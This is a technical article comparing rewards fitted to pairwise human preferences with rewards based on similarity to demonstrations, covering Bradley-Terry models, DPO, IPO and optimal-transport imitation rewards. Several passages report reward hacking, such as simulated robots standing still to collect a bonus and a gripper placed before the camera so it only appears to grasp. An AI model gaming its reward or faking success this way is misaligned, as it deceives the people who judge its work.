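# Rewards Learned from Pairwise Preferences and Rewards from Similarity to Reference Behaviour: How Robust Are the Resulting Policies?

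## Two ways to give a learner a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical scores, called rewards, for the results. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward. Traditionally a programmer writes the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows a good one, so developers compute the reward from something people supply. They may ask people which of two behaviours is better and fit a scoring function to the answers, or they may collect examples of good behaviour and reward the agent for resembling them. Developers use both methods with simulated and physical robots and with language models. Researchers disagree about which method is more robust when the human input is faulty, or when the agent trains hard enough to find flaws in the reward.

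### Policies, trajectories and returns

A common test case is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation page for this simulation, describes a flat figure made of a torso, thigh, leg and foot, with three hinges between them. Every 0.008 seconds the agent receives eleven numbers for the robot's height, angles and velocities (the state) and outputs three numbers, the torques to apply at the hinges (the action). The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. Running a policy for up to 1,000 steps produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions. Each step also earns a reward:

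reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of squared torques)

The return is the total reward along a trajectory. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. They then search for the policy with the highest expected return. A robot that hops at two metres per second earns about 3 per step, for an undiscounted return of about 3,000 over a full run, compared with about 1,000 for a robot that stands still.

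In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained Hopper and several related robots on formulas of this kind, and their method found policies that collected the second figure, the bonus for not falling, by standing still for a thousand steps. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, the bonus is 5 per step, so a motionless robot earns nearly 5,000, while another group had counted 2,500 as success on that task. Mania and his co-authors avoided this problem by subtracting the bonus during training. The formula's designers probably added the bonus to help policies that move constantly because their actions are partly random.

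A programmer can fix Hopper's reward formula once somebody notices the fault, but other tasks have no obvious formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

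*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same scheme to language models. The model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The environment only appends that token to the text, so after "The color of the sky" the model may add "is" and then "blue". Only the reward is not well defined. Some mathematics and programming tasks have rules for checking an answer, but no rule measures whether a reply is helpful or a summary is good, so developers have to build that reward from human data.

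### One task, two kinds of help

Suppose two people each want to teach Hopper to hop, and neither may use the formula.

One way is to have people pick the better of two short clips, without giving either a numerical score. Christiano and his co-authors asked contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds. The instructions for Hopper were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which the centre was higher. People could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers then fitted a network, the reward model, to give chosen clips higher total scores than rejected ones, using the Bradley–Terry model to convert a difference in score into a probability of being chosen. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, and people compare new clips of the policy as it changes.

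The other person supplies a single clip of good hopping, perhaps by steering the robot by hand or by picking a good run out of old recordings. At every step the software compares the robot's current posture and speed with those in the clip and gives a higher reward the closer they are. The reward depends as much on the definition of "close" as on the clip. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether timing counts and whether a wrong knee angle matters as much as a wrong speed.

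Demonstrations and preferences leave out different information. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate this with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Demonstration data contain one polite, apologetic reply. Preference data pair that reply with a worse one, which advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The pair adds a direction of improvement that the single example lacks. But it does not show how good the better reply is, because both replies in a pair can be bad.

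### The data and the reward are separate choices

The two teachers differ both in what they provided and in how software turned it into a reward. The two choices are independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

| | Reward is a score fitted to rankings | Reward is a measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| **People give comparisons** | Reward model fitted to choices between clips | SARA: similarity to the preferred clips as a set |
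| **People give examples** | D-REX: score fitted to rankings generated from the examples | GAIL: how well behaviour passes for the examples |

The method of Christiano and his co-authors is in the top left. SARA (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, 2025) starts from the same kind of pairwise labels, but it sorts the members of each pair into a preferred and a non-preferred set and rewards similarity to the preferred set. Preference labels can therefore be used to build a similarity reward, which the usual contrast of "preferences versus demonstrations" obscures.

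*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which produces a ranking from examples alone. D-REX trains a policy to copy the examples, adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assumes that the noisier runs are worse. It then fits a score to this ranking, which requires no human judge. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator, a classifier that separates the examples from the policy's own output, and rewards the policy for output that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the examples.

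The table's columns overlap slightly. A discriminator is also a fitted network, and it belongs on the right only because it learns to measure resemblance and is never trained on a ranking by quality. The table is still useful for interpreting experiments. A trial that compares a clip-comparison reward model with GAIL changes both the data and the form of the reward, so it cannot show which change was responsible for the result. Two methods in the same row, trained on the same human input, make a much cleaner comparison.

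### Five meanings of "robust"

Papers on both kinds of reward describe their policies as robust, but the word often means different things. It can refer to how a policy is affected by at least five things: wrong labels, flawed references, optimisation pressure, changed conditions, and a different random seed or training algorithm.

A label is wrong if it differs from the one the labeller would give by applying their own criterion carefully, as when a tired contractor picks the clip in which the robot hopped backwards. Experimenters usually imitate such errors by flipping labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to draw a fixed share of the pairs at random and swap the winner and loser. A noise rate of 20 per cent on 10,000 pairs therefore reverses 2,000 of them. A robust policy would get about the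 same return as one trained on the clean labels. Random flips are convenient, but they are probably easier to handle than real errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats real noise as dependent on the instance, meaning that some pairs attract more mistakes than others. Random flips also don't represent honest disagreement between two careful people with different tastes, since neither person has made an error.

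Reference behaviour can be flawed because the demonstrator is clumsy, or because someone who does the task well by hand struggles to do it by remote control. At a minimum, a robust policy should not copy the flaw. Brown and his co-authors set a higher standard, in which a policy outperforms its demonstrator if its expected return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations. They also add a stricter test, in which it must exceed the return of the best demonstration.

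Training searches for whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, defines reward hacking as optimisation that reaches high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility, and its examples include wordy and repetitive answers. Measures of closeness to reference behaviour can, in principle, be exploited in the same way. A measure based only on leg angles would reward a robot for making hopping motions while lying on its back. With a robust reward, the desired quality keeps rising, or at worst levels off, as the measured reward rises. If the quality falls while the measured reward still rises, the policy is over-optimised.

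Conditions change when the floor gets slippery, or when users bring prompts unlike any in the training data. A robust policy would lose little performance under these changes without retraining. One can also test whether the reward still works by using it, unchanged, to train a new policy in the new conditions. The two tests may give different results. This question overlaps with the previous one because a policy changes its own conditions during training. According to the same survey, it may come to produce outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. It therefore helps to ask whether a change came from the environment or from the policy.

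A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights of a network. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce quite different behaviour. When Mania and his co-authors trained Humanoid from a hundred seeds, some runs produced a figure that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. At the time, many papers compared methods on three to six seeds, few enough for luck to decide which method ranked higher. A robust method would give similar results across many seeds and keep its advantage when someone changes the reinforcement learning algorithm.

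All five tests need a measure of how good the behaviour really is. In simulation, researchers hide the hand-written formula from the learner and use it only to score the behaviour. This is convenient, but the formula may include things no judge could see. For example, Christiano and his co-authors removed the torque penalty from their robot tasks because torques are not visible in a video clip.

### Offline training and the D4RL score

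In online training, the policy acts and the algorithm learns from the new trajectories. In offline training, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and nobody runs the policy until training is over. Online, the policy can reach states where the reward is wrong and exploit the error, but people can also look at the new behaviour and correct the reward. Offline, the learned reward scores old recordings, so if the policy comes to favour a bad action that the recordings lack, the data cannot expose the mistake. Many offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which probably makes offline experiments a mild test of how well a reward of any form withstands optimisation.

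Much of the offline evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled. Its Hopper datasets show how the quality of recorded behaviour varies:

- "random": runs of an untrained policy;
- "medium": a million steps from a policy whose training the researchers stopped early;
- "medium-replay": everything recorded on the way to that medium level, about 200,000 steps;
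- "medium-expert": an equal mixture of medium and expert behaviour, two million steps.

Other D4RL tasks involve an ant-like robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen, and a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. One kind of dataset for the hand has only 25 human demonstrations per task.

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so D4RL converts them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

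A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a return of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert. A policy with a return of 6,000 therefore scores 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 51.

The "expert" used as the reference differs between tasks. For Hopper and HalfCheetah it is another trained agent, for the simulated hand it is a policy that first copied human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning, and for the ant maze and the kitchen it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Where the reference is a trained agent, a better policy can score above 100. Researchers often choose an algorithm's settings by trying policies out in the simulator, which a truly offline user could not do. This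 makes methods look better than they would be in use, so Fu and his co-authors set aside separate tasks for tuning.

### Fine-tuning language models and the drift penalty

Training a language model to follow human wishes usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by a strong model, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. They minimise the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x. Roboticists call the same procedure behavioural cloning. Although it uses examples, it does not use a similarity reward, because it does not score responses that the model generates itself.

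Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses, a reward r(x, y) scores them, and training raises the probability of the high scorers. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀, which is typically the fine-tuned one, and so they maximise the average over the model's own responses of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gave some response a probability of 0.01 and the new model gives it 0.2. The ratio is 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's reward by about 0.3. Zeng and his co-authors give the exact optimum, a policy proportional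 to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). As β increases, the reward has less influence and the optimal policy stays closer to the starting model.

*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it discourages reward hacking and preserves the model's command of language. The penalty works with both rewards fitted to preferences and rewards based on similarity to reference behaviour. It is itself a kind of similarity term, which blurs the contrast between the two approaches in practice, since a language model trained on preferences is usually also penalized for moving away from a model that learned from examples. But the penalty measures distance from the starting model rather than from good behaviour, so it does not discourage bad habits that were already common in the starting model.

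## The case for fitting a reward to pairwise preferences

A drift penalty limits how far training can move a policy, but it gives no direction for improvement. Supporters of preference-based rewards argue that the direction should come from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, because people can judge behaviour they cannot perform and can compare two results more consistently than they can score one. They add that a reward fitted to such choices assigns a value to any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

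### Judging behaviour that nobody can demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues were thinking of robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies, which people find hard to control. Few people could work Hopper's three hinges to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The researchers trained Hopper to flip, land upright and repeat using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, and the robot trained on it flipped much less elegantly. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in the Atari racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. Team members made the comparisons for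 all three behaviours, so these results don't show how well outsiders would have done.

Outside contractors did most of the judging on tasks with a known reward formula. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 labels that software generated from the true reward, policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the fitted reward also credits moves that usually lead to reward later. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent beat the standard algorithm at Enduro, where labellers favoured any progress towards passing a car, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips are confusing to judge. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

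The claim that people compare more consistently than they score is based mainly on the team's experience with labellers. The team also ran an experiment where software gave the reward model either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where reward sizes varied widely, but neither format was consistently better on Atari. Because the feedback came from software, the experiment supports comparisons as a training signal but provides little evidence about human consistency.

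Comparisons are also cheap. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run. But people can only reward what they can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

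Preference labels are still widely used. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. In robot control, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues argue in *PAWS* (2026) that preferences are often easier to give and more reliable than demonstrations, particularly when remote operators differ in skill. Developers rely on preferences somewhat less where software can check an answer. Zeng and colleagues describe how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first trained it with rule-based checks of mathematics and code. A version trained only with those checks mixed languages in its answers, so the developers returned to examples and preferences in the final stages.

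### From choices to a reward

To fit a reward, developers need a formula that turns scores into choices. Let R be the total score of a clip, which is the sum of the reward model's scores for its steps. A person comparing clips A and B perceives each total with some random error, as R_A + ε_A and R_B + ε_B, and picks the larger. They therefore pick A whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than R_A − R_B. If the two errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of picking A is

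P(A over B) = σ(R_A − R_B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of formula chess federations use to turn a gap in Elo ratings into a chance of winning. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both totals changes nothing and the zero point of a fitted reward is arbitrary. Christiano and his co-authors therefore rescaled the fitted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy.

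Training the reward model means choosing its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Let μ be 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

loss = −μ log P(A over B) − (1 − μ) log P(B over A)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap R_A − R_B is simply P(A over B) − μ, the predicted probability minus the label. In terms of the network's weights θ, the gradient is

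∇loss = −(μ − P(A over B)) × (∇R_A − ∇R_B)

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient. If the person chose A, the step raises A's total and lowers B's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to B.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 5 and clip B a total of 3. The gap is 2, so the model's probability that A is preferred is σ(2), or 0.88. If the label says A, it widens the gap with a weight of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the labeller chose B by mistake, the label narrows the gap with a weight of 0.88. One reversed label therefore has about as much effect as seven correct ones, and the effects cancel at a gap of 2 when 12 per cent of the labels on such pairs are reversed. At a gap of 5, the weights are 0.007 and 0.993. The loss gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking, which speeds up learning when those labels are correct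 but also gives labelling errors extra influence.

### Training step by step

The method of Christiano and his co-authors runs four processes in a loop:

1. **Collecting pairs.** The current policy acts, and software cuts its trajectories into clips. Three reward models predict the winner of many candidate pairs, and people see the pairs on which the predictions differ most. A judgement takes three to five seconds. The researchers found that on some tasks this selection did worse than choosing pairs at random.
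2. **Fitting the reward model.** The software discards pairs that people could not compare and minimises the cross-entropy loss on the rest. Each of the three models trains on its own random sample of the labels, and the final reward is the average of their rescaled scores.
3. **Labelling the data.** The reward model scores every step of the policy's new experience, including the vast majority that no person has seen.
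4. **Training the policy.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats these scores as the reward, and the loop starts again.

When the researchers instead collected all the labels at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long rallies.

Offline, each stage happens only once: people compare recorded clips, the reward model scores every recorded step, and the policy trains on the result.

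### The Preference Transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced what is now a standard reward model for offline control. Earlier reward models mostly scored each step from the current state and action alone, and weighted all steps equally. Kim and colleagues doubted that people judge clips this way. Viewers see events in order, so an early event can affect how they rate a later one, and a few striking moments can decide which clip they prefer.

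Their reward model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One part computes a reward r_t for each step t from that step and the ones before it. Another part uses the whole clip to compute a weight w_t, which measures how much the step contributes to the judgement. The weighted sum Σ w_t r_t replaces the plain total of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. If every weight were 1 and each reward depended only on the current step, this would be the original model.

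The researchers collected between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset and trained policies with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm. The table gives averages over eight runs per dataset. The maze and locomotion figures are normalised scores, and the robot arm figures are percentages of successful attempts.

| Tasks | True reward | Reward from current step only | Reward from history, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
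|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The transformer's advantage is largest in the maze, where a judge has to notice which way the ant is heading. On Hopper's "medium-replay" data, the score rises from 12 with the simplest reward model to 85 with the transformer. But the simplest model did better on one of the lifting tasks (91 against 87), and in the hardest maze the transformer scored 20 where the true reward gave 44. With 300 comparisons, the transformer also taught Hopper a new behaviour, a double backflip. A reward based on the current step failed to teach it because the reward has to keep track of the number of rotations.

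The researchers labelled the clips themselves, which probably gave cleaner data than a crowd would. They also repeated the experiments with labels that software computed from the true reward. These labels often differed from the human ones, and on some easy tasks the simpler reward models did better with them. Experiments with simulated labels, which are common in this field, may therefore overstate how well the simpler models would do with human labels.

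A remaining weakness is that the comparisons constrain only the total reward for a clip, while policy training needs a reward for each step. A five-step clip with a total of 5 could earn 1 per step or all 5 on the last step, and both versions predict the same choices but train the policy differently. The Preference Transformer adds another mismatch, because it uses both rewards r_t and weights w_t to predict choices, but policy training uses only the rewards. Taranovic and colleagues avoid single-step rewards by weighting whole segments when they update the policy. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated manipulation and locomotion, but the labels came from an oracle with access to measures such as the true reward.

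### Direct preference optimisation

For language models, developers can use the Bradley–Terry model without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimal policy under the drift penalty, proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives, for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻,

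loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Developers minimise this directly by adjusting the language model, which acts as its own reward model. The weights of 0.12 and 0.88 at a gap of 2 still apply. With β at 0.1, a gap of 2 means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Spread over a 200-token response, this is a modest shift per token.

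Rafailov and his co-authors found that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning pipeline on summaries and single-turn dialogue, and needed less computation and tuning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes DPO as widely adopted because it works well and is simple to implement.

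Reinforcement learning and DPO reach the same optimum only under ideal conditions. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the only label marks the first as better than the second. Reinforcement learning with the drift penalty can never move to the third response, because the penalty would be infinite. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second response's probability falls to zero, even if most of the probability moves to the third response, which no label covers. They also cite a comparison on dialogue data in which GPT-4 judged reinforcement learning better in 42 per cent of cases and DPO better in 30 per cent, with the rest ties. DPO never trains on responses that the current model generates, so gaps in the preference data are likely to hurt it more.

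### One scale for everybody

Both methods assume that a single number per behaviour explains people's choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions for language models. Every response has one fixed true value. Each labeller perceives that value with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better to them. The difference between a labeller's biases on the two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt. Under these assumptions, labellers who disagree share a criterion and differ only by chance. If 60 per cent prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a detailed one, the fitted reward for the short answer is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same if everyone wanted short answers but careless clicks produced the same split.

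A single scale also forces preferences to be transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Groups can violate this even when every member is consistent. Zeng and his co-authors illustrate it with three people who rank three answers:

- the first person ranks them C, A, B;
- the second ranks them B, C, A;
- the third ranks them A, B, C.

Suppose two of three annotators prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority.

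One alternative is to fit a model that predicts the winner of any pair without assigning scores, and then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average (a Nash equilibrium). In the example, this policy would produce each answer a third of the time if the starting model also favoured none of them. Zeng and his co-authors cite an experiment on summaries in which such a policy won about 60 per cent of comparisons against a model trained in the usual way. Training is harder because it has to solve a two-player game instead of maximising one score. Such circles may also be rare in real preference data, in which case a score can still be a good approximation.

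Sun and his co-authors defend the practice on different grounds. Developers typically compare each response only once, far too rarely to estimate its score separately, but a network can learn from features that responses share. Under smoothness conditions, Sun and his co-authors prove that the predicted choice probabilities converge on the true ones as the data grow. They also argue that the exact logistic curve is unnecessary because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished responses. The argument is less convincing for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where the optimal policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores, or for robots, where stretching the scores of single steps can change which trajectory has the highest total.

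### Choices that look certain

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection that applies even when one scale fits everybody. Suppose people always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry formula can produce a probability of exactly 1 only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. With an infinite gap, the formula for the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the drift penalty has no effect on that pair.

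Small samples can make uncertain preferences look certain. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, five labellers will all choose it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With one label per pair, as is typical for language models, every pair looks unanimous. The fit then goes wrong because the gradient from a correct label never reaches zero. Its weight is 0.12 when the two responses' rewards differ by 2 and 0.007 when they differ by 5, so unless something else stops it, training keeps widening the gap long after the ranking is right.

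Gheshlaghi Azar and his co-authors think that DPO suffers more from this than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, and the drift penalty then works as intended. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the form given by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss is

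loss = ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] − ½ )²

IPO trains the policy towards a gap of exactly ½ and pulls it back if the gap grows larger. In tests on small artificial problems with a handful of actions, it avoided the overfitting that DPO showed. A large network uses the same weights for thousands of pairs, so similar pairs with opposite labels may keep the gaps small in practice, although a network large enough to memorise its data could still fit every label.

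Defenders of fitted rewards have several replies that keep the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and his co-authors penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. Taranovic and his co-authors stopped training early, based on accuracy on held-out pairs. Developers can also use soft labels, which replace a target of 1 with, say, 0.9. The reward gap that minimises the loss is then log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, instead of infinity.

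Christiano and his co-authors used a related method, assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95. When all labels agree, the best-fitting gap is still infinite, but reversed labels have less influence on the fit. At a gap of 5, the weight of a reversed label falls from 0.99 to about 0.11.

More data help most when several people judge the same pair. If 80 per cent of many labellers choose one response, the best-fitting reward gap between the two responses is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. New pairs with one label each help only to the extent that the network treats similar pairs alike. Other researchers have added a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* reports guarantees for both changes that hold when the data cover the responses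 of one good policy, even if the data omit much of what other policies would produce.

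## The case for rewarding closeness to demonstrations

Those guarantees still need data that cover one good policy. Supporters of similarity rewards prefer to start from a recording of good behaviour rather than comparisons. A full Hopper trajectory contains 1,000 steps of eleven numbers each, while a choice between two clips gives a single yes or no. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues point out in *RoboCLIP* (2023) that people therefore have to answer many such questions before an agent has a useful reward. Luo, Jiang and colleagues add in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) that demonstrations are a more natural way to specify many tasks than a reward formula, and that labelling recordings with human preferences can be expensive. Comparing the amount of raw data exaggerates the recording's advantage, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and the recording doesn't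 show which of the eleven numbers matter.

Supporters also argue that reinforcement learning on closeness corrects mistakes that plain copying makes worse.

### Why copying drifts off course

Ho and Ermon (2016) note in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that behavioural cloning, which simply copies recorded actions, tends to succeed only with large amounts of data because its errors compound. Suppose a cloned Hopper policy leans slightly too far forward. No demonstrated state has that lean, so the policy never learned the right torques for it, and its next error is probably larger. If the policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving familiar states at each step, its chance of having stayed within them is 37 per cent after 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

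A similarity reward has a value in every state, including those the demonstrator never visited. When the policy reaches such states during reinforcement learning, it tries different actions and earns more for those that bring it back towards the demonstrated path. The policy can therefore learn to recover in ways the demonstration does not show. The reward can also be computed from states alone, so the demonstration can be a video, whereas behavioural cloning needs the demonstrator's motor commands.

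Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, compared cloning with similarity rewards on nine tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. With two demonstrations per task, cloned policies succeeded in 2.5 per cent of attempts, even though cloning had access to the expert's actions. Policies trained by reinforcement learning with the paper's own similarity reward, which used only the videos, succeeded in 61 per cent. But these policies also practised for a million steps in the simulator, while the cloned policies had no practice, so the gap reflects the combined effect of the similarity reward and the practice.

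### Four measures of closeness

Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, write this family of rewards in a common form. Let s_i be the agent's state at step i of T, e_j the expert's state at step j of T′, and c(s, e) the distance between two states. Then

r(s_i) = −Σ_j w_ij c(s_i, e_j)

The weights w_ij determine which expert states count at each step. The simplest choice, Min-Dist, puts all the weight on the nearest one:

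r(s_i) = −min_j c(s_i, e_j)

Luo and his co-authors set the weights by optimal transport in a method called OTR. Think of each trajectory as a set of sand piles, one per state, with a total weight of 1. A transport plan μ_ij gives the amount of sand that moves from agent state i to expert state j, and the software looks for the cheapest plan:

minimise Σ_ij μ_ij c(s_i, e_j), where Σ_j μ_ij = 1/T for every i and Σ_i μ_ij = 1/T′ for every j

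The reward for a step is its negative transport cost, −Σ_j μ_ij c(s_i, e_j), where μ_ij is the mass moved from state s_i to expert state e_j and c is the cost per unit of mass. Every expert state must receive its share of the mass, so an agent cannot score well by staying near one part of the expert's path. Sinkhorn's algorithm, which approximates the optimal transport, labels a million steps with rewards in about a minute.

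Optimal transport ignores the order in which states occur. Fu and his co-authors correct this in TemporalOT with two changes. They replace the distance between single states with the average distance over k consecutive steps, and they allow sand to move only between steps whose numbers differ by at most m:

c̃(s_i, e_j) = (1/k) Σ_h c(s_{i+h}, e_{j+h}) for h from 0 to k − 1, with μ_ij = 0 if |i − j| > m

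With m at 10, step 50 of the agent's trajectory can match only steps 40 to 60 of the expert's.

Seg-Match, which Dong and colleagues introduced, enforces order without solving a transport problem. It cuts the demonstration into T consecutive segments Γ_1 to Γ_T of nearly equal length and compares each step with the nearest state in its own segment:

r(s_t) = −min c(s_t, e) over the states e in Γ_t

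If the demonstration is twice as long as the agent's trajectory, the agent's step 10 is matched against expert states 19 and 20. If the demonstration is shorter, the agent's leftover steps are matched against the final expert state.

All four rewards usually use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two state vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Before offline training, researchers pass each reward r through an exponential function, α exp(βr), and rescale it.

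TemporalOT and Seg-Match both assume that the agent moves at roughly the expert's speed. When Fu and his co-authors varied the speed of the demonstrations, TemporalOT's success rate on one task fell from 94 per cent at the original speed to 92 per cent at double speed and 44 per cent at quadruple speed.

### Standing still and running backwards

The example of a robot on a number line shows how these rewards differ. The expert visits positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the distance between two positions is their absolute difference. The table gives the cost of three other paths, where a lower cost means a higher reward. Here, TemporalOT uses a window of one step and does not average over neighbours.

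| Agent's path | Min-Dist (total) | Optimal transport (average) | TemporalOT (average) | Seg-Match (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Runs backwards: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Starts one step late: 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |

The transport weights add up to 1, so the two transport columns are averages over the four steps, while the others are totals. Dividing Seg-Match's totals by four gives 1.5, 2 and 0.75.

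Min-Dist gives the motionless robot a perfect score because position 0 is one of the expert's states. Optimal transport penalises the motionless robot, since three of the four piles must move to positions 1, 2 and 3, a total distance of 6 and an average of 1.5. But optimal transport gives the backwards run a perfect score, because the robot visits the same four places. If the demonstration showed a drawer opening, a run that closes it would also get a perfect score.

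Seg-Match compares position 3 with 0, 2 with 1, 1 with 2 and 0 with 3, so the differences add up to 8. TemporalOT can swap the two middle steps, which reduces the total to 6, an average of 1.5 per step. With a window as long as the path, it would again give the backwards run a distance of zero. Enforcing order also means that the robot that starts late loses reward for the delay, even though it follows the expert's path correctly.

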